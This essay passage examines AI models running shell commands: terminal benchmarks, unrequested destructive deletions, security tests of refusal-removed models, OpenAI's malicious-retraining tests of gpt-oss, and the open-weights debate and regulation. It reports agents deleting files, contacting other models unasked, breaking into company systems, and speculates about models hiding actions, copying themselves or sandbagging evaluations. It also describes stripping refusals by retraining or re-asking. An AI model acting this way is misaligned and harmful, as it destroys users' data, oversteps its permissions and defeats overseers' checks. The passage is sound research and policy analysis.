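Yang and colleagues gave models up to ten turns per task. Vicuna-13B, an open model, improved from 16.0% with a single turn to 24.5%, and GPT-4 improved from 34.0% to 48.5%. Vicuna's gain was much smaller than independent tries would give. With a 16% chance of success on each try, at least one of ten would succeed 83% of the time. Some tasks were faulty, which limited what any model could score, and a model that fails a task also tends to fail it again. In late turns, the models often repeated earlier commands.

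Their harness also gave the models help they wouldn't get in a hobbyist's setup. It ended the run as soon as the scorer found the answer correct, whereas aquarium had no such check and continued to its command limit. When gpt-3.5-turbo had to decide for itself when to stop, its score fell from 46.5% to between 20.5% and 28.0%. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the drop only hints at how much the automatic stop helped.

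Feedback doesn't help when a command runs without errors but does the wrong thing. When a request had a clear opposite, nl2sh-3b's answer did the opposite about 14% of the time, for example by listing the largest files first when the user wanted the smallest.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. After a wrong `ls`, the model can try again, but a wrong `rm` may delete files that the next attempt needs. For ordinary requests, two people judged that 2.0% of nl2sh-1.5b's commands would destroy or corrupt data that the user had not asked to touch. For requests designed to cause trouble, the figure was 11.0%. At 2% per command, a run of 35 commands has a more than even chance of including at least one such command.

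That is a rough estimate. The true rate for ordinary requests could plausibly be from 0.7% to 5.7%, which would make the chance over 35 commands between 22% and 87%. Many of the commands in a loop also only read files, which is harmless.

### Longer tasks in a terminal

Terminal-Bench tests whole jobs, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), it has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, a container, automatic tests and a reference solution. The tests check whether the job is complete, so a model can make mistakes and fix them without lowering its score.

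Open models have improved greatly on Terminal-Bench. When its developers tested two very large open models on an early version, Qwen3-235B solved 6.6% of the tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 5.7%, according to Jacobs and colleagues. The open-weight scores on version 2.1 in the table come from Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) and, for Laguna S 2.1, from its developer Poolside (2026). The API scores come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* and the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

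| Model | Type | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 90.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 88.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | API | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | API | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | API | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 81.0% |
| Laguna S 2.1 | Open | 70.2% |

By autumn 2026 the best open models had caught up with the leading API models on this benchmark. Their exact order means little because the scores come from different harnesses. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex but 78.2% in the benchmark's own harness. That 5.2-point gap is larger than the one between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra.

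The gap is much wider on harder work. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from researchers' own projects. Claude Opus 5, an API model, solved 30.0% of them, while the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 8.1% and 7.1% in the same harness. Kimi K3 had solved nearly 90% of the older benchmark. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that high scores on existing benchmarks may not carry over even to routine work, because the tasks often differ from what developers do at a terminal.

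Part of the improvement comes from practice. GPT-J had learned about shells only from text. Reflection AI trained its open model Beam, which scored 80.1%, on more than 100 million graded attempts at tasks in nearly a million practice environments.

The leading open models are also far too large for a gaming card. Beam has 501 billion parameters, which would take about 250 GB of memory even at 4 bits each. Laguna S 2.1, with 118 billion, runs on a single Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI work. The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model* reports that Laguna's score drops to 60.4% if it doesn't reason before acting.

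*Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026) reports a score of 59.3% on version 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that deleted a developer's files while the developer was out. This score is not strictly comparable with those in the table, which are for version 2.1, because that version fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. At 4 bits per weight, the model needs about 13.5 GB of memory, so it fits on the same 24 GB card that could run GPT-J in 2022.

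### Security tasks with and without refusal training

Developers train most current models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can try to undo that training. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested how such changes affect a model that works through a command loop. They compared four open models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less and then published.

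The 30 tasks used small pieces of code with known flaws, in a sandbox with no outside targets. There were six tasks of each kind: finding a flaw, checking whether it was reachable, showing that it could be triggered, confirming that a repair worked, and writing a report. The models ran locally, the harness carried out permitted actions automatically, and a program checked the results. Each version attempted every task five times. With some extra prompts for the largest model, this came to 1,500 runs. Another 800 runs on ordinary programming tasks served as a comparison.

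| Model | Success, standard version | Success, altered version | Altered runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

An action counted as unsafe if, for example, the model tried to leave the sandbox or reach an outside system.

None of the 31B Gemma runs contained a refusal, so refusals do not explain why the standard version did worse than the altered one. The standard version was less likely to name the relevant part of the code in its final answer, and in one example it read the right file and then named the wrong function. The altered Gemma models also did much better on the ordinary programming tasks, so the alteration, or something that came with it, had changed more than their willingness to help with security.

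The altered Llama got worse mainly because it could no longer use the harness properly. David and Gervais labelled 124 of its 150 runs as tool failures, compared with 35 for the standard version. No model showed that a flaw could be triggered, and none confirmed a repair.

Lack of skill limited these models more than refusal did. The largest had 31 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for open models that solve 90% of Terminal-Bench tasks.

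### What a score leaves out

Most of these benchmarks check whether the requested result appeared and do much less to check what else the model did. Jacobs and colleagues point out that under InterCode's scoring, a command could list a folder correctly, then delete the system's configuration files, and still get full marks, because the scorer monitored only a few folders. When they extended the monitoring to most of the disk, they found 18 tasks that the earlier method had scored wrongly.

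Even so, their published formula scores tasks that ask only for output on that output alone, so the same command would apparently still pass. When a task involves files, creating one unnecessary file lowers the score as much as deleting one that matters. Their scorer also doesn't check for network traffic or programs left running, like the two background scripts that Ash started in *Agents of Chaos*.

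Westenfelder and colleagues found one unrequested deletion by accident. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to remove empty folders, it wrote a suitable command, then added another that deleted `/dev/null`, a special file that programs use to discard output. This broke the container, and the harness made a new one. On a personal computer, the damage could have been a serious nuisance.

Unrequested actions need not be destructive. When Reflection gave Beam access to the web, it began to look for other language models and send them questions, although that phase of its training had not included browsing. This may well be a sensible way to finish a task, but a user who had given Beam private files might object if it sent their contents to another company's model.

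Every run in these benchmarks also starts with an instruction that somebody has checked and ends with a test that defines success. A model left at a terminal with a vague goal, or none, has no such test to pass or fail. Researchers could still count how often it repeats itself and record which files it changes, whether it tries to use the network, and whether it ever stops, but none of these benchmarks does that for a model without a task.

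## The argument over releasing weights that others can connect to tools

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't know who will connect the model to a shell or whether that person will approve commands before they run. Keeping control of the weights does little to stop a careless user from losing files, but it is much more useful against someone who wants a model's help to break into a network. It might also help if a model worked against the person running it.

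### The controls a developer loses

A company with an API model can withdraw or repair the model for everyone at once, watch how people use it, and close accounts. It can also keep its restrictions in place, because customers can retrain the model only in ways the company allows. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer permanently loses these options when it releases weights. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

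| Control | Accident by a careless owner | Deliberate misuse | Model working against its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling or repairing the model | Helps later users only | Yes, once the company knows | Yes, if no copies exist elsewhere |
| Watching its use | Rarely in time | Often | Perhaps, if the requests show signs of it |
| Cutting off a user | No, since nothing marks the user out beforehand | Yes, until the user opens another account | Ends the loop, but not programs it has started |
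| Keeping restrictions in place | Very little | Partly | Only if the restrictions worked to begin with |

The best-documented accidents involved API models, whose developers had all of these controls. Claude Code deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and Anthropic could hardly have stepped in that quickly. Anthropic's control over Claude didn't protect Shlegeris's desktop either. Restrictions on harmful requests wouldn't have helped much, because `rm -rf` is an ordinary command that a useful agent sometimes needs. After an accident, though, a company can correct its model for all users, whereas people who have downloaded weights must find and install a new version themselves.

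The controls matter most against deliberate misuse. OpenAI's review kept River from simply opening aish to everyone, and Cramer was probably right that OpenAI would have banned Kilcher. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that attackers still get past the safeguards on AI systems at a high rate. People who have the weights face even less of an obstacle. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's security tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

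A model that works against its user, rather than misreading a request, might hide what it is doing or keep going after the user tells it to stop. If it runs only on a company's servers, the company can stop responding to the harness, which then gets no more commands. Someone running an open-weight model can switch off their own machine, but nobody can switch off all the others. An open model with a shell might also be able to copy itself, since its weights are a file on the same disk. No hobbyist run described so far shows a model doing that.

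But holding the weights doesn't guarantee control. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests, according to *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express). Both developers could have shut their models down, but they first had to notice that something was wrong.

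### EleutherAI's case for release

In 2021, EleutherAI argued for releasing large models mainly because safety research needs them. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and some abilities appear only in larger models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were not catastrophically dangerous. It wanted researchers to study them before far more dangerous ones arrived.

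The group also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 165,000 times the size of GPT-J), because nobody could know what it might do. But size has turned out to be a poor guide to ability. Qwen3.6-27B is less than five times the size of GPT-J and completes more than half the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A limit based on size alone would not have prevented its release.

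EleutherAI next argued that others could build the same thing. It thought that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had come from OpenAI's paper, which showed how simple the method was. It listed six other large models that companies and research institutes had already built. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and saw no way to keep the technology from them.

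The claim that anyone could have built GPT-J was right about well-funded organisations but less so about everyone else. EleutherAI's largest model was much smaller than GPT-3, and downloadable models of GPT-3's size appeared only two years after the GPT-3 paper. So releasing GPT-J gave people at home something they could not have made themselves. The risk was small because GPT-J was not very capable, which is a separate argument.

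EleutherAI also argued that holding back language models would not protect the public from disinformation, because troll farms were cheap and already at work. It compared the models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with. The comparison may be fair for text that people read, since readers can learn to be sceptical. But EleutherAI's argument, like OpenAI's post about GPT-2, did not cover text that a computer executes, and a shell does not check whether a command is harmful before running it.

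Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, later became more cautious. In 2022 he helped found Conjecture, an AI safety company with a default policy of non-disclosure. It would not normally publish models, but might make exceptions. Leahy said this policy forced the company to think about the long-term effects of each piece of research beforehand, instead of trying to limit the damage afterwards.

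He did not disown the earlier releases. He still thought the danger came mainly from people knowing that large language models were possible and that bigger ones worked better. He also pointed out that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. EleutherAI continued to publish openly after he changed his own practice at Conjecture, where anyone who wanted to publish had to justify it.

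### Whether open weights speed up work on harnesses

Some people worry mainly about what thousands of hobbyists might build around open models, and less about any particular model. If models are already close to being very capable agents and mainly lack the right harness, releasing weights could bring that harness sooner by letting many more people experiment. The image model Stable Diffusion is a precedent. After its weights were released, users developed new ways to control poses, keep characters consistent and combine models.

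The usual reply is that people can connect an API model to a shell just as easily. The early tools mostly support this, since most of them began with OpenAI's models. Someone who only wants to try a new loop has little need for the weights.

Cost complicates the reply, because long loops use a lot of text. AISI calculated that one long run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Those are prices for using the models over the internet, but open weights help keep such prices down. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, any company with servers can offer an open model, so the hosts compete on price.

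Open weights make a bigger difference to people who want to change the model. Poudel could train and give away small models that write shell commands, and others could publish versions of Gemma and Llama that refused less. The same freedom helps safety researchers. David and Gervais could compare those altered models with the originals only because both were available to run.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

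OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. The company therefore tried retraining the models as such an attacker would before releasing them.

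Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the method. They imagined an attacker with good technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They worked on the larger model in these steps:

1. They trained it further with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.
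2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to find.
3. For computer security, they gave it a terminal in a container and trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, an API model, and with open models from other companies.

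The first step is worrying on its own. A fairly routine round of further training undid OpenAI's refusal training, although an expert team carried it out.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. But the model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally a little better than the other open models. OpenAI's internal safety committee concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

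The security training achieved little. It improved the model's results on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack, no model succeeded without hints. gpt-oss failed in the ways that agents generally fail. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early. Refusals were not the cause, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks.

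Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were small, their harness was simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They also did not give the rival open models the same treatment, so those models may be more dangerous than the comparison suggests. In that case, gpt-oss would add less risk, but open models in general would be a greater concern.

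Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent, but made the final decision itself. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise this lack of outside oversight and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release, much as OpenAI had expected.

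The tests also examined what a skilled attacker could get gpt-oss to do, so they don't show how often it would delete the wrong folder by mistake for an owner who had turned off approval and left it running overnight.

### Marginal risk and a baseline that moves

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is an example of the marginal-risk test. Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

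The second term includes everything people can already do with existing models, search engines and ordinary software. This makes the test fairer than asking whether a model could ever do harm, since a shell script can delete files too. A home user who gives shell access to an open model instead of an API model probably adds little risk of accidental deletion. Open weights add more risk when the user is someone whose API account a company would close.

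The difficulty with judging marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, an outside group, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. While OpenAI was still testing, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and roughly matched it. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making the model any safer.

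Small increases in risk can therefore add up to a large one. If every developer releases a model only when it raises the existing risk by no more than 5%, the risk could still more than double after 15 such releases (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend also looking at the absolute level of risk.

Bengio and colleagues consider marginal risk a useful test but hard to apply, because the effect of a release depends on what people later do with the model. They value open weights for research and for people who can't afford to train their own models, and they don't call for a ban. But they think developers should evaluate the risks before releasing weights, including what the model can do after someone retrains it. They also find it unclear who should be accountable when a modified open model causes harm.

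Estimates from the beginning of 2026 put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. In computer security the gap has been narrower. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably have been harder. Even so, this was a large improvement on gpt-oss, which lost track of time limits and gave up early.

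AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare. On that view, a developer of closed models gives defenders a kind of advance notice, but four months is not long for a hospital or a small company to fix its systems.

### Greenblatt's weighing of costs and benefits

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, considered a much more dangerous case than a model that deletes files. He asked whether developers should release the weights of a model that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expected such releases to cause many deaths but still thought they might do more good than harm.

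He estimated that open models of this kind would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Most of that average comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. He put the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so his total also depends on how far above 0.1% the increase is and on worse pandemics. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which gave a yearly cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits would be as large.

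He thought open weights could lower the chance that AI systems would later take control from humanity, by letting researchers outside the companies study and retrain capable models and by showing the public what AI can do. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average.

Twenty percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A release would have to reduce that toll by only one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths. This explains how Greenblatt could reach his conclusion, but the conclusion is fragile because nobody can measure an effect that small. If open weights slightly increased the danger of a takeover, for example by speeding up AI development, the same calculation would count just as heavily against release.

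One reader thought safety researchers mostly used small open models and had barely touched the largest, so releasing the most capable weights would add little to their work. Greenblatt agreed that this was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. Another reader pointed out that a country unable to build a leading model might still be able to retrain one for weapons.

Greenblatt did not campaign for release, which he described as accepting many deaths for an uncertain gain. But he thought people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against releasing models at that level of ability. His view would change once models could speed up AI research considerably, perhaps making methods improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Both abilities depend on what a model can do with tools, so question-and-answer tests alone would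 not be enough to detect them.

### Who gets to use the full model

Others defend open weights because they distrust restrictions on access. Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that people with a complete model can do far more than people who may only send it requests. He warned that if governments license the development of powerful models, a few companies will have that advantage over everyone else, including the governments, and other powerful groups will try to steal the weights or train their own. He preferred to let many people study and use the models, so that more people could find and counter threats.

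Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use models rather than how they develop them. He argued that a model only calculates numbers and can do harm only when someone connects it to something. The command loop fits this argument well, since GPT-J could not delete a file until somebody wrote a harness. Howard also suggested requiring people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

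His approach works best when the authorities can find the person responsible and the harm is small enough to repair. It is much less useful against a pandemic. Howard proposed protecting dangerous facilities and equipment, such as laboratories and machines that print DNA, but that takes time, and a published model is available immediately.

The argument became prominent again in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open model Kimi K3. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* describes a letter in which 25 companies and other organisations asked US lawmakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. The signatories argued that restrictions would drive innovation abroad, and that open models let researchers everywhere find flaws. Google and OpenAI signed later. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors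 selective bans over blanket restrictions*, most of the companies behind the letter had a business interest in open models.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In a post that Anthropic published, he asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He was especially worried about biology, where an attacker with a good model might work quickly while a defence took years.

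The programmer antirez replied that open models were the mildest of AI's risks. He expected the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company while it was testing a new model, and the break-in at Hugging Face gives that prediction some support. One employee could also leak a closed model, which would have the same effect as an open release but without the preparation. He was most troubled that a few chief executives were making decisions for humanity that nobody had chosen them to make.

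He also argued that companies release open models only after testing them. That is too generous, because some developers publish no tests comparable to OpenAI's. But antirez and Amodei disagree less than the dispute suggests. antirez wanted an international organisation of experts to judge whether a model is safe enough, rather than a company deciding alone.

### Where the remedies act

| Where it acts | Examples | Who has to act | Main weakness |
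|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tests after retraining; filtered training data; release in stages | The model's developer | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| In the harness's defaults | Approval and sandbox switched on; a limit on commands | The harness's developer | Users can change the settings |
| On the owner's machine | A container; a restricted account; backups kept elsewhere | The owner | Many owners won't bother |
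| In law | Duties to assess risks; fines; export controls | Governments | Copies already exist |

A developer's best opportunity to limit misuse comes before release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data made models ten times more resistant to malicious retraining than adding defences later. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores. The results don't necessarily conflict, because halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it.

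Filtering dangerous commands out of the training data is of little use for the shell. A model that had never seen `rm` could not do ordinary work at a terminal, and administrators and intruders use the same commands to scan a network. Developers could instead let the model run commands in a loop without human approval, record what it changes without being asked, and publish the results. Such tests could still miss a model that deliberately performed badly to seem harmless.

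Safer harness defaults are a better way to prevent accidents than restricting weight releases, because they work the same way with open and API models. A user who keeps the default settings is much safer with aish, which asks for approval, than with OpenClaw, whose sandbox is optional. Defaults have almost no effect on a deliberate attacker, who can edit the harness or write another one in an afternoon.

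A restricted account or a container would have prevented many of the accidents at home, and backups kept elsewhere would have reduced most of the others to a nuisance. Accounts and containers help less if a model is trying to get out. Like the defaults, they do nothing to stop an owner who intends harm.

### Current and proposed rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models, with some exceptions. The European Commission began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Developers' basic duties, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), are to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

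Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from most of the documentation requirements, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and pass on the model. A licence like OPT's, which ruled out commercial use, would not qualify.

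The exception doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must assess and reduce dangers that include cyberattacks and loss of control. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists access to tools, how the model is released and the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that can affect this risk. Developers therefore can't leave the risks of connecting a model to a shell entirely to the people who connect it.

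Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. A restriction could end the use of an API model in Europe, but with an open model it could only stop the developer from offering further downloads, and the copies people already have would still work. Soares mentions US lawmakers who want developers to build in a "kill switch", and they face the same obstacle.

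The Act also exempts purely personal, non-professional activity from its duties for people who use AI systems, so it does not require someone who connects an open model to a shell at home for fun to keep an approval step. Ordinary laws still apply if the model's commands break into someone else's computer.

In the United States, the dispute has mostly been about Chinese models. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report from July 2026 that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all of them. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, wants more American releases. It proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

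China may restrict exports of its AI models. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, draft rules cover models that meet thresholds including 10²⁶ calculations in training, two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten. The public consultation ran until 15 November 2026. The rules would not restrict access to certain AI services through APIs and websites, so foreigners might still be able to use a model whose weights they could not download. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing models already released would have no practical effect.
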